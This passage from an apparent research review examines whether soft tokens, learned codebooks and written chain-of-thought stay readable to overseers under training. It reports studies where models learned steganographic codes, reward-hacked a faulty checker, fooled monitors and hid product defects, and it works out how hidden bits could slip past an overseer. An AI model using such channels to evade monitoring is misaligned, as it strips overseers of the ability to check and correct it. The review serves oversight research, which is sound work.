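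Keeping the input close to real words matters when a model has not been trained on any other input. Zhang and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. With Soft Thinking, the model solved 83.3 percent of them. When they fed back the final internal vector, as Coconut does, but without Coconut's training, it solved none. When they fed back an equal-weight average of the top five tokens, it solved 6.7 percent. Even with Soft Thinking, the inputs differ enough from those used in training that the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, so they added a rule that ends the reasoning after a long run of very confident steps. Without that rule, the score fell to 73.3 percent.

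The paper describes the resulting reasoning as highly readable. In its main example, multiplying 43 by 34, writing down the top token at each step gives a tidy solution of 96 tokens, compared with 157 for ordinary reasoning. This is weak evidence of readability, because it leaves out the weights and the other tokens in each mixture. The paper also plots the top three tokens at each step. The weights were spread out when the model was choosing what to do next, and one token had nearly all the weight during exact arithmetic.

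### The room left in the weights

Suppose a model has three words with two-number embeddings: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0, −1). Here are two soft tokens it could produce.

| | Soft token 1 | Soft token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weight on B | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Weight on C | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Vector passed on | (0.9, 0.06) | (0.9, −0.06) |
| Top word | A | A |

An overseer who sees only the top word reads "A" in both cases. But a neuron in the next pass that responds to the sign of the second number gets opposite inputs, so the soft token can carry one bit that the overseer misses.

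Showing the overseer all three words helps because B and C change places. But the model could also change the weights of B and C from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.06 and 0.04. The words would stay in the same order, while the second number in the vector would change from 0.06 to 0.02. The overseer would have to read the exact weights and know what the differences between them meant.

This is the same kind of leak as in the crow and raven example, but a soft token can leak information through several numbers, because a mixture of 15 words has 14 weights that can vary independently. However, the concept models' label predictors had been trained on soft values, whereas Soft Thinking uses a model that has never been trained on mixtures, so it hasn't learned to use this extra capacity.

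The approximation behind Soft Thinking also suggests a way to check whether a model is using the weights as probabilities or as a code. If the next pass treats them as probabilities, moving 0.06 of the weight from B to C can change the probability of any answer by at most 6 percentage points. A bigger change means the weights affect the answer more than their stated meaning allows. That counts as leakage, even if it is an accident of the network's nonlinearity.

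Mixtures largely close the off-vocabulary route. A direction that barely affects the word scores also barely affects the weights, so almost none of it reaches the next pass. Information can still pass through small differences in the scores, which an overseer would probably ignore.

### Whether pretrained models use the weights

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, checked how much each word in a soft token affects the next step. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on competition mathematics and compared the model's next prediction when given the full soft token, its top word alone, or its second word alone. The full soft token nearly always led to almost the same prediction as the top word, and often to a completely different one from the second word.

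This could mean that the second word usually had very little weight. Wu and colleagues therefore picked steps where the top two words led to different continuations and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens to list the words each layer ranked highest. In the first two or three layers, the soft token's list overlapped increasingly with the lists for both words. After that, its overlap with the top word's list rose to 100 percent, while its overlap with the second word's list shrank. The network seems to start on both continuations and then drop the one with less weight.

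The result is much like always choosing the most probable word, which tends to produce repetitive reasoning. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. For the last column, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities before computing the weights, which lets a less likely word receive the largest weight.

| Model | Words drawn at random | Always the top word | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
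|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Plain soft tokens did worse than ordinary sampling on all three models, which contradicts the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported. With noise, soft tokens beat ordinary sampling by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The other words in the mixture may therefore help a little, and Wu and colleagues found some steps where the reasoning continued differently after the soft token than it would have after its top word alone. Over a long solution, these steps gradually moved the reasoning away from what the model would have written by always choosing the top word.

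Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, used a more controlled test. Every 50 steps, they paused Soft Thinking and ran the model twice from the same preceding context, once with the soft token and once with only its top word. They then compared the model's internal vectors at five depths. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for Qwen2-1.5B. For QwQ-32B, the KL divergence between the two runs' logit-lens predictions never exceeded about 0.1 and fell to around 0.0001 in the middle layers.

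One reason is that most soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one word. For QwQ-32B, the average entropy of the weights was 0.26 bits, about the same as a 95.5 to 4.5 percent split between two words. The worked example above has twice that entropy. Many of the mixtures also combined words irrelevant to the reasoning, such as two kinds of opening bracket.

Peaked weights are only part of the explanation. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight, the states in the middle layers were still close to those the top word alone would have produced. They traced this to ordinary pretraining, where learning to predict a single next word seems to teach a model to settle on one word. They fed equal mixtures of random words to public checkpoints from throughout Pythia-1B's training and measured the entropy of the output. The entropy started near its maximum and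 fell steadily as training went on.

But the weights still have some effect on the model. On 500 mathematics problems, QwQ-32B scored 97.1 percent with ordinary reasoning and 96.8 percent with its best soft-token settings. With three equally weighted words, it scored 94.0 percent and its reasoning was about a quarter longer.

These results make it unlikely that pretrained models extract much information from the weights, but they don't rule out a short code. In the worked example, both soft tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the embedding of A, yet they differ by a full bit. That figure isn't directly comparable to the results of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who measured vectors inside the model rather than input vectors, but it shows that very similar vectors can still differ in a way that matters. The test also swaps one token at a time, so it can't show the combined effect of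 many small differences over thousands of steps. These gaps probably don't matter much for a model without soft-token training, because nothing in its training would have led it to develop a code, but they matter more if the same test is used on a model that has had such training.

### When training includes the latent thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied Coconut, whose training does include latent thoughts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three newer models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on the logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues had used. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. This agrees with Aswal and colleagues' finding for GPT-2 and extends it to larger models.

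This seems to be because the Coconut models learned to get the answer straight from the question and then copy it from thought to thought. When the researchers converted the thoughts into probabilities over the vocabulary, the final answer had most of the probability from the first thought onward. In a model trained to write out its reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest until the end, when the final answer overtook it.

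Small models trained from scratch, by contrast, relied heavily on their thoughts. On a simplified version of the puzzles, a two-layer model scored 94.5 percent with its thoughts and 13.8 percent without them. A 12-layer model scored 91.2 percent with them and 34.1 percent without. The thoughts put most of their probability on the correct next step and some on other steps that were possible from the same point, as expected if the model is keeping several options open. This happened even when the researchers first trained the model on written solutions to the puzzles.

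The width of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. With about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with 768 numbers per vector scored 96.0 percent, and a 12-layer model with 320 numbers per vector scored 72.4 percent.

The models trained from scratch are more worrying for oversight because they show that a model can learn to depend on several possibilities held in one vector when its training is built around doing so. The results on pretrained models may therefore reflect how developers train models today more than what mixtures can carry. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that their experiments didn't cover soft tokens trained with reinforcement learning, where the pressure to use the weights should be stronger.

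### Adding noise so that reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning has to compare different attempts at the same problem. When a model reasons in ordinary text, its attempts differ because it samples words at random, but it doesn't sample soft tokens, so the same question always produces the same reasoning.

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved this by adding random noise to each soft token:

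ẽ = Σᵢ pᵢEᵢ + σε,

where ε is a vector of independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. If e is the soft token before noise, the log-probability of getting a particular ẽ is

log π(ẽ) = −‖ẽ − e‖²/(2σ²) + constant.

For each problem, the model produced 32 noisy chains of soft tokens, each followed by an answer that a program checked. The training compared each chain's reward with the average for the other 31. When a chain did better, the update raised its log-probability, which moved the model's soft tokens towards the noisy vectors that happened to work. When a chain did worse, the update moved the soft tokens away from its noisy vectors.

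This gives training finer control over the weights than ordinary reinforcement learning has, because it can reward a slightly different mixture and not just a different word. But the gradient from the answer flows back through Coconut's thoughts and not through the soft tokens, so a code would have to emerge by trial and error, which is probably slower.

Noise also limits how much a soft token can carry. Each dimension of the vector can convey at most

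½ log₂(1 + S/σ²) bits,

where S is the average squared size of the signal in that dimension. Butt and colleagues set σ to 0.33 times the typical size of the embeddings. A signal as large as an ordinary embedding could then carry up to about 1.7 bits per dimension.

A signal hidden in the small weights can carry much less information, at most about 0.05 bits per token in the worked example. The noise there would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, while the two soft tokens differ by only 0.12 in the second number, so a component that received one of them would identify it correctly only about 60 percent of the time. However, if the model repeated the signal in 100 soft tokens, averaging them would identify it more than 99 percent of the time. Butt and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens of reasoning, so a model could still use a code despite noise at this level, but it would need many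 tokens to do so.

The noise also protects less after training, since a developer can turn it off and let even the smallest differences through. It does prevent training from reliably rewarding tiny differences. If a code were useful enough, training could make the differences larger, but that would also make them easier for an overseer to notice.

### Soft and discrete inference after training

Butt and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then ran each one in several ways. The table shows results for the models trained on soft tokens. "Discrete" means the model passed on only its top word at each step, and "soft" means it passed on the full mixture without noise. The MATH-500 problems are harder than those in GSM8K.

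| Model and training problems | GSM8K, discrete | GSM8K, soft | MATH-500, discrete | MATH-500, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 77.2% | 74.5% | 43.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 76.8% | 76.3% | 44.5% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 77.9% | 77.5% | 44.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 81.6% | 44.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 82.9% | 82.9% | 54.7% | 54.7% |

Soft inference never scored higher than discrete inference on these two benchmarks. On a third, a set of olympiad problems, it scored higher in one of five comparisons. Over all 15 comparisons, discrete inference scored 1.1 points higher on average, though many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. Butt and colleagues chose which version of each soft-trained model to test by how well it did with soft inference, so the selection didn't favour discrete inference.

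Taking away the mixture weights didn't make the models worse, as it should have if they had learned to store something important there. Whatever they learned about solving these problems therefore survives in the choice of words. A related version of the method, where the mixtures were almost pure words plus noise, supports the same conclusion. Training still worked when the noise was as large as the embeddings and broke down only when it was three times as large.

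Training a model with soft tokens and then deploying it with discrete ones has advantages. Soft-trained models did about as well as ordinarily trained ones on a single attempt, and usually solved more problems when given 32 attempts. After training on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 44.7 percent on MATH-500 with soft training, but only 20.2 percent with ordinary training. An overseer of the deployed model would see ordinary text, although the choice of words can still encode other information.

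This comparison can't show that the weights carry no information. It measures accuracy, so it would miss any content that doesn't help with mathematics problems. For example, a model could use the weights to record that a question looks like a test, and score the same without them. The weights might also repeat information that the words already carry, in which case removing them wouldn't lower accuracy. And discrete inference produces a new chain of reasoning instead of replacing the soft tokens in an existing one, so a model could rely on the weights when they are available and solve the problem another way when they aren't.

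### Keeping the noise inside the vocabulary

Noise added directly to a soft token almost always pushes it outside the set of vectors that a few words can make. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, avoid this by adding the noise to the log-probabilities instead, as Wu and colleagues had done without training:

gᵢ = log pᵢ + εᵢ, yᵢ = exp(gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/τ), e = Σᵢ yᵢEᵢ.

Here εᵢ is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, so word i gets the largest weight with exactly the same probability that ordinary sampling would choose it. The input is always a mixture of words, so an overseer who logs the weights knows exactly what the model received. Logging the weights matters because the vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues show that different weightings of the whole vocabulary can produce the same vector.

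They used the top five words and a temperature τ of 0.1, which makes the mixtures very peaked. A gap of 0.3 between two values of g becomes a 20 to 1 ratio between their weights. In the worked example, B would typically get less than a billionth of A's weight, so the next pass could hardly use B. A mixture is worth reading only when two or more words have nearly equal values of g.

On five mathematics benchmarks, models trained and run this way beat models trained and run with ordinary text by an average of 0.13 points on a single attempt and 2.19 points with 32 attempts. This is the best evidence so far in favor of soft tokens after training, but the single-attempt gain is tiny. Zheng and colleagues think the 32-attempt gain comes from training several words at each step instead of one, which needn't involve any information in the mixture weights. The models were also trained differently,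 so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mixture weights from that of the training.

Raising the temperature to 0.25, or keeping the least likely words in the mixture, made training collapse, and the model drifted far from its original behaviour. The researchers suspect that the softer mixtures were too unlike the single words the model had originally learned from. For now, this instability limits how much freedom a developer can give the mixture weights, though a better training method might remove it.

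After training, the model produced soft tokens that put a lot of weight on both "Yeah" and "No", which Zheng and colleagues hadn't seen before. They interpret these as the model keeping two lines of reasoning open. That's plausible, but it comes from looking at examples, and nobody has checked what the model does with these mixtures. An overseer who saw only "Yeah" would miss the weight on "No", and one who saw both words would still have to guess whether the pair reflected uncertainty or had come to mean something else.

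No published study has measured leakage in soft tokens after long reinforcement learning. Butt and colleagues trained for only 4,000 steps, with two problems per step, and neither they nor Zheng and colleagues set out to look for hidden content. A proper test would take a trained model's reasoning, keep the same words in the same order throughout, and replace the exact weights with standard ones. If the answers changed by more than the shift in probabilities could explain, the weights would be carrying extra information. Engels and colleagues did something similar when they compressed DiffusionGemma's vectors. For soft tokens, the test should be repeated during training and should examine the model's behaviour as well as its benchmark scores, because accuracy figures would miss a code unrelated to the answers.

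## Discrete tokens and written reasoning under training pressure

When a language model writes its reasoning as text, it passes on one token at a time and discards the probabilities that token was sampled from, which soft tokens would pass on as exact weights. This makes written reasoning the language-model version of a hard concept bottleneck. Gradients also can't flow back through the random choice of a token.

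But written reasoning differs from a hard concept layer, where the error rates limit how much extra information can get through. Written reasoning has no list of correct labels, and a model can word the same step in many ways without making a mistake, so its choice of wording can carry extra information too. Discrete tokens are also not necessarily readable.

### A learned codebook

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model that reasons in discrete tokens that aren't words. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), replaces a written solution with a few entries from a *codebook*, a list of 10,000 learned vectors.

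To learn the codebook, they turned about a million written solutions into images and ran them through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR 2, a model that reads text from pictures. The encoder compresses up to 2,048 text tokens into at most 256 vectors. The method adds a little random noise ε to each vector h and replaces it with the nearest codebook entry:

code = argmin_k ‖h + ε − c_k‖,

where c_k is entry k. A decoder then learns to reproduce the original solution from the chosen entries alone. Straight-through gradients let the decoder's mistakes adjust the encoder, so an entry comes to mean whatever helps the decoder rebuild the text.

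Chang and colleagues then added the 10,000 entries to a language model's vocabulary. They trained the model to connect the codes with the text they stand for, and then to write codes between a question and its answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers but also giving a smaller reward for readable codes. The decoder translated the codes into text, and the model received this smaller reward if a frozen language model could answer the question with the help of that text.

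With Qwen3-4B as the base model, DLR solved 62.2 percent of GSM8K using an average of 6.5 codes per problem. Direct answering solved 27.4 percent, and written reasoning solved 83.1 percent with about 120 tokens. Each code can carry at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits.

The evidence that people can read the codes is much thinner. It consists of six translated examples, most of which follow the right arithmetic with small slips, such as a changed name. One example is a problem about how long a lemon tree takes to make money if it costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The translation multiplies $90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. The number of lemons never appears in it, yet the model gives the correct answer, one year.

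The translated steps don't lead to the answer. Chang and colleagues describe this as noise in reconstructing the numbers and conclude that the codes still capture the correct logic. Either the decoder misread the codes, or the model got the answer from the question without them, and an overseer reading the translation couldn't tell which. Stopping the model after four codes lowered its average accuracy by 12.4 points, so it needs the codes, or at least the extra computation they allow. A better test of the translations would replace one code with another and check whether the translation and the answer change in matching ways.

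The codes could also change meaning during reinforcement learning, which updates the language model while the codebook and decoder stay frozen. The readability reward only partly counteracts this, because the frozen model that checks the translation is also given the question and can sometimes answer it despite a bad translation.

DLR would fail the rule that Sheffield and colleagues proposed for readable layers because it adds outputs that don't appear in human text. Written English satisfies the rule, but further training can still change what the words convey.

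### Penalties on written reasoning

The most direct way to put pressure on written reasoning is to penalize what it says. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, did this with small models and a list of banned strings. Their basic reward was

r = r_task − p, with p = 1 − e^(−kn),

where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and n is a weighted count of the banned strings in the reasoning. In one task, k was 0.075, so the penalty was 0.07 when n was 1 and 0.53 when n was 10. Very short responses lost points too, which stopped the model from avoiding the penalty by writing nothing.

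In that task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to follow a coin through a series of flips and say which side ended up on top. The penalty covered the names of the two sides. In one of three runs, the model learned to write other symbols instead and still got 98 percent of the answers right. The other two runs didn't converge in the six hours allowed.

Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model was using these symbols to solve the problem. They began its reasoning with the same symbol every time, so the symbol stood for the wrong side of the coin on about half of the problems. Accuracy fell to 55 or 56 percent, depending on the symbol, but stayed at 98 percent when they used the same opening text without the symbol. The model was relying on the symbols as it had relied on the banned words.

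Banning more strings didn't solve the problem. On a multiplication task, the researchers expanded the list of banned strings from one to about 70, and each time the model wrote the operation in a way that wasn't on the list.

The habit also spread to words that nobody had penalized. A 7-billion-parameter model was penalized for using characters' names when it answered questions about what the characters in stories knew and believed. In tests on stories with new names, it replaced those too, though it still used some names, and its scores stayed roughly the same. It had therefore learned more than a fixed list of substitutions.

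Skaf and colleagues used a simple text search as their monitor, so a careful human reader might have worked out what many of the substitutes meant. But when banned words disappear, a developer could easily conclude that the reasoning behind them has disappeared too.

### Pressure that comes through the answer

Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when it rewards only the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to give safe-looking answers may start to make its reasoning look safe as well. Second, because each answer depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance.

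In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) saw reasoning become misleading even when the reward did not depend on looking safe. One of their tasks used hard mathematics problems and a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine attempt, including some correct steps, and then give a negative answer. A monitor that read the reasoning became much worse at spotting the cheating.

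The researchers also had a language model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 on *legibility* (how easily a person can follow the text) and *coverage* (how completely the text explains the answer). After training on task reward alone, legibility was at least 3.97 on all three main tasks. Coverage was 2.13 on mathematics problems, 0.98 on translating theorems into the proof language Lean, and 0.81 on programming. Reasoning can therefore be almost perfectly readable and still leave out most of what an overseer needs to know.

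Rewarding the model for convincing the monitor that it wasn't cheating made the monitor even less accurate. On the programming task, cheating declined for about 400 training steps, then returned once the model learned to fool the monitor.

Training on tasks doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines reports that such training can make reasoning more informative early on, and finds that any improvement depends heavily on the training data. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

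### Hiding a message and hiding a computation

Skaf and colleagues' coin model wrote in a code without disguising it as normal text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) calls this *encoded reasoning*. The paper compares it with *steganographic messaging*, in which a model uses ordinary-looking text to hide information it already has, and *steganographic reasoning*, in which it carries out a calculation inside text that seems to be about something else.

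In their main experiments, a model answered an ordinary question while recording a series of hidden values in its answer. The prompt supplied these values in the messaging tasks, but in the steganographic reasoning tasks the model had to calculate each one from the previous one, for example by keeping a running total or tracking a ball as it moved among five cups. The researchers switched off the model's chain of thought, so it could write intermediate results only in the answer. GPT-5-mini rated how suspicious the answers looked.

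The table shows how many steps of fine-tuning on correct examples the models needed to record 95 percent of the values correctly.

| Model | Total: message | Total: calculation | Cups: message | Cups: calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
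| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models that learned to hide the calculation needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training to do so as they did to hide a message. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps.

Reinforcement learning produced an even clearer gap between hiding messages and hiding calculations. On a simpler task with two possible values, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to hide messages almost perfectly in about 100 training steps, but after 760 steps it got only 69 percent of the hidden calculation right, when guessing would give 50 percent. The first value was correct, but values from the third onward were little better than guesses. The model had probably calculated the first step or two internally and then written down the results,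 which only requires hiding a message.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to read the last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the ordinary answer, all in one pass. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the main exception to their results.

That exception was a cover task that called for many arbitrary choices, so the parts of the answer that carried the code served no other purpose. GPT-5.5 could use the code with only instructions and examples. It got the final answer to a hidden 24-step calculation right 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it answered without any written steps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a shorter version in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger Qwen model learned it within 30 steps even when the reward depended only on the final hidden answer,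 but the smaller model failed under that reward.

The researchers changed one recorded value to test whether successful models were using their hidden notes. Beyond the first three or four positions, none of the models returned to the correct sequence. Some continued from the false value and others lost track, which is good evidence that they had been relying on the notes.

These results make it less likely that current models can hide a long plan in ordinary reasoning. They are less reassuring about short messages, such as a single bit that signals a test, because messaging is the skill that models learned easily. Schulz and colleagues also warn that AI agents' transcripts contain many arbitrary choices, like those in the exceptional task. They tested the most capable models only with prompts, so training might bring out more ability.

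### The steganographic gap

Measuring leakage in a concept model requires the true value of each concept, and English text has no equivalent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how much the text helps two readers. The *Receiver* may know a hidden code. When the concern is a model's own reasoning, the Receiver is the model that wrote it. The *Sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

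Both models answer a set of questions with and without the text. Let I_rec be the improvement in the Receiver's score when it has the text, and I_sen the improvement in the Sentinel's. The *steganographic gap* and its normalized form are

Δ = I_rec − I_sen and Δ̃ = 1 − I_sen/I_rec.

Suppose both models answer 50 percent of the questions correctly without the text. With it, the Receiver gets 98 percent and the Sentinel gets 62 percent. The text raises the Receiver's accuracy by 48 points and the Sentinel's by 12, so the gap is 36 points. The normalized gap is 36/48, or 0.75, which means the Sentinel can't access three-quarters of the text's usable information.

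The steganographic gap measures only the information a particular reader can use, while mutual information doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. For example, an encrypted message still contains all of its information for someone with unlimited computing power, but a reader without the key can't use it.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to use code words in the coin task. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel could decode none of the code words, 0.29 when it could decode half of them, and about zero when the Sentinel was the same model as the Receiver. They also trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, and the gap grew with the number of training examples.

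The result of an audit depends on what the auditor asks. In one experiment, encoding part of a text barely affected how well the Sentinel could use it to solve problems, but made it much harder to tell whether the text mentioned being evaluated.

Even when the gap is zero, written reasoning can leave out the real reason for a decision. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide them from the summaries. In the training data, the correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, but the model lost reward for mentioning it. After training, both this model and an ordinary one could predict about 88 percent of the decisions from the summaries, so there was no positive gap. Yet neither could infer from the summaries the applicant's nationality, which was the real reason for the decisions.

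The measure also has practical weaknesses. If the Sentinel does badly because of a poor prompt, an innocent text can look steganographic. If the Receiver deliberately does badly on the auditor's questions, a real code can go undetected. The auditor also needs questions with known answers, so the gap is better suited to checking for a specific hidden message than to searching for an unknown one.

### Paraphrasing the reasoning

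If a code depends on exact wording, paraphrasing the text should destroy it. A second model can paraphrase the reasoning before the first model continues from it. Doing this throughout training should also make such codes less likely to develop, because a code that is always destroyed can't increase the reward. However, some signals are part of the text's content and can survive even a good paraphrase.

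Anthropic uses paraphrasing to test for codes that models may have learned during reinforcement learning. It collects a trained model's reasoning, has another model paraphrase it, and fine-tunes the original base model separately on each version. If the base model improves more with the original text than with the paraphrase, some of the useful information may have been in the wording. Researchers run similar tests on written explanations of internal vectors.

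Anwar and colleagues point out that either result can mislead. The paraphrase may lose a legitimate reasoning step, which makes ordinary text look coded, or the base model may fail to learn a real code from the examples, so the test misses it.

They also trained a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap. Training rewarded it for shrinking the gap and penalized it for changing the Receiver's answer, so it had to make the hidden information available to the Sentinel rather than delete it. On the coin task, it nearly closed the gap while leaving the text just as useful to the Receiver. A paraphraser trained without the gap reward did not achieve this. Revealing hidden information is more useful to an overseer than deleting it, but it would be harder to train a paraphraser to do this for a code whose subject nobody knows.

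### Rewarding informative reasoning

A developer can reward a model for reasoning that reveals more about what it will do, rather than rewrite the reasoning afterwards. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, the aim is to increase I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning gives about the output beyond what the prompt already gives. This doesn't require labels for bad behaviour or feedback from a monitor.

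Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, estimate it by having the model answer the same prompt n times. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π gives the model's probabilities and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts.

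Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.1 given the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward before the length adjustment is log₂(0.8/0.275), or about 1.5 bits. If the output had a probability of 0.8 given any of the four, the reward would be zero, because its own reasoning would be no more useful for predicting it than the others.

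Reasoning can be informative without helping an overseer, though. If Y is the property of the output that the overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Training could increase only the second term, which covers everything else about the output. It could also lead the model to write the information in a private code, since the model's own probabilities determine the reward.

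Their earlier study of monitorability combined this reward with one for fooling a monitor. On the programming task, the model stopped cheating during training, and coverage rose from 1.67 to 2.60. In a separate test, Anwar and colleagues told a model how the reward worked. Judges found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1 percent of cases, but under one prompt the share of reasoning that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 percent.

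*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the reward as a separate stage after other training and adds a safeguard against private codes. It limits how far the probabilities of outputs given the prompt and reasoning, π(O | X, Z), can move from those of the starting model. The measure of distance is the *χ² divergence*, which for new probabilities p and old ones q is

χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p − q)²/q.

If a piece of reasoning used to lead to two outputs equally often and now leads to one of them 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.64. The method therefore penalizes giving old text a new meaning, but not switching to different text. It also caps the reward within each group of attempts, so making the most informative reasoning even more informative earns no extra reward.

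The researchers tried this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding the cheating from a monitor. A cheating program passes the tests the model can see but fails a hidden test.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
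| Information reward and limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the share of programs with cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85 percent to about 17 percent. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained, so much of the improvement came from the model cheating less. A test that swapped reasoning between models supports this. It showed that correct programs became more common mainly because the repaired model wrote reasoning that the original model would already have turned into correct code. Without the limit, the model cheated less often, but more than two-thirds of its programs were neither cheating nor correct.

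The method worked better on a customer-support model that had learned from training documents describing a monitor to conceal product defects. When a product had a defect, the model originally denied it 55.6 percent of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5 percent of those denials. After the repair, the model denied defects 24.5 percent of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of those denials.

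A third test used a model whose reasoning had become less informative because training rewarded brevity. The repair recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on one set of science questions while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent. Anwar and colleagues say their method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability across the three cases, which overstates these results.

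The training also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicting unsafe responses improved from 63.8 to 74.6 percent in balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on each of two similar benchmarks. But the reasoning often became longer, growing from 71 sentences to 115 on one set of science questions at the looser setting of the limit.

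The safeguard against private codes discourages new codes, but it can preserve one that the model already uses, because it keeps the old connection between text and output. The coin model's substitutes already predicted its answers very well, so this reward would do little to move it back to plain words. The method is probably better at repairing reasoning that leaves things out than reasoning that encodes them. Measuring the steganographic gap before and after training would help show whether the extra information is available to an overseer or only to the model.

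## Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* trains one model to convert an internal vector into English text and another to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Both learn to make the rebuilt vector match the original. Reconstruction tests how much of the vector's information the text keeps, since a fluent description can still leave out most of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), introduced the method, and Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design.

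The text is a bottleneck between these two models, not inside the model they describe, which works from its original vectors and never receives the text. The method is still a useful test of readable bottlenecks because it puts ordinary English under strong optimization pressure without rewarding readability.

### Turning a vector into text and back

The method starts with three copies of one language model. The *target model* stays frozen and supplies a vector h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. The researchers substitute h for the embedding of a placeholder in the *verbalizer*'s fixed prompt, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last internal vector into an estimate of h, written AR(z).

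Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the estimate,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where the average covers many vectors and the explanations that the verbalizer samples for them. The researchers scale every vector to length 1 first. They report results as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average vector. A reconstructor that always guesses h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the trained pair gets this down to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

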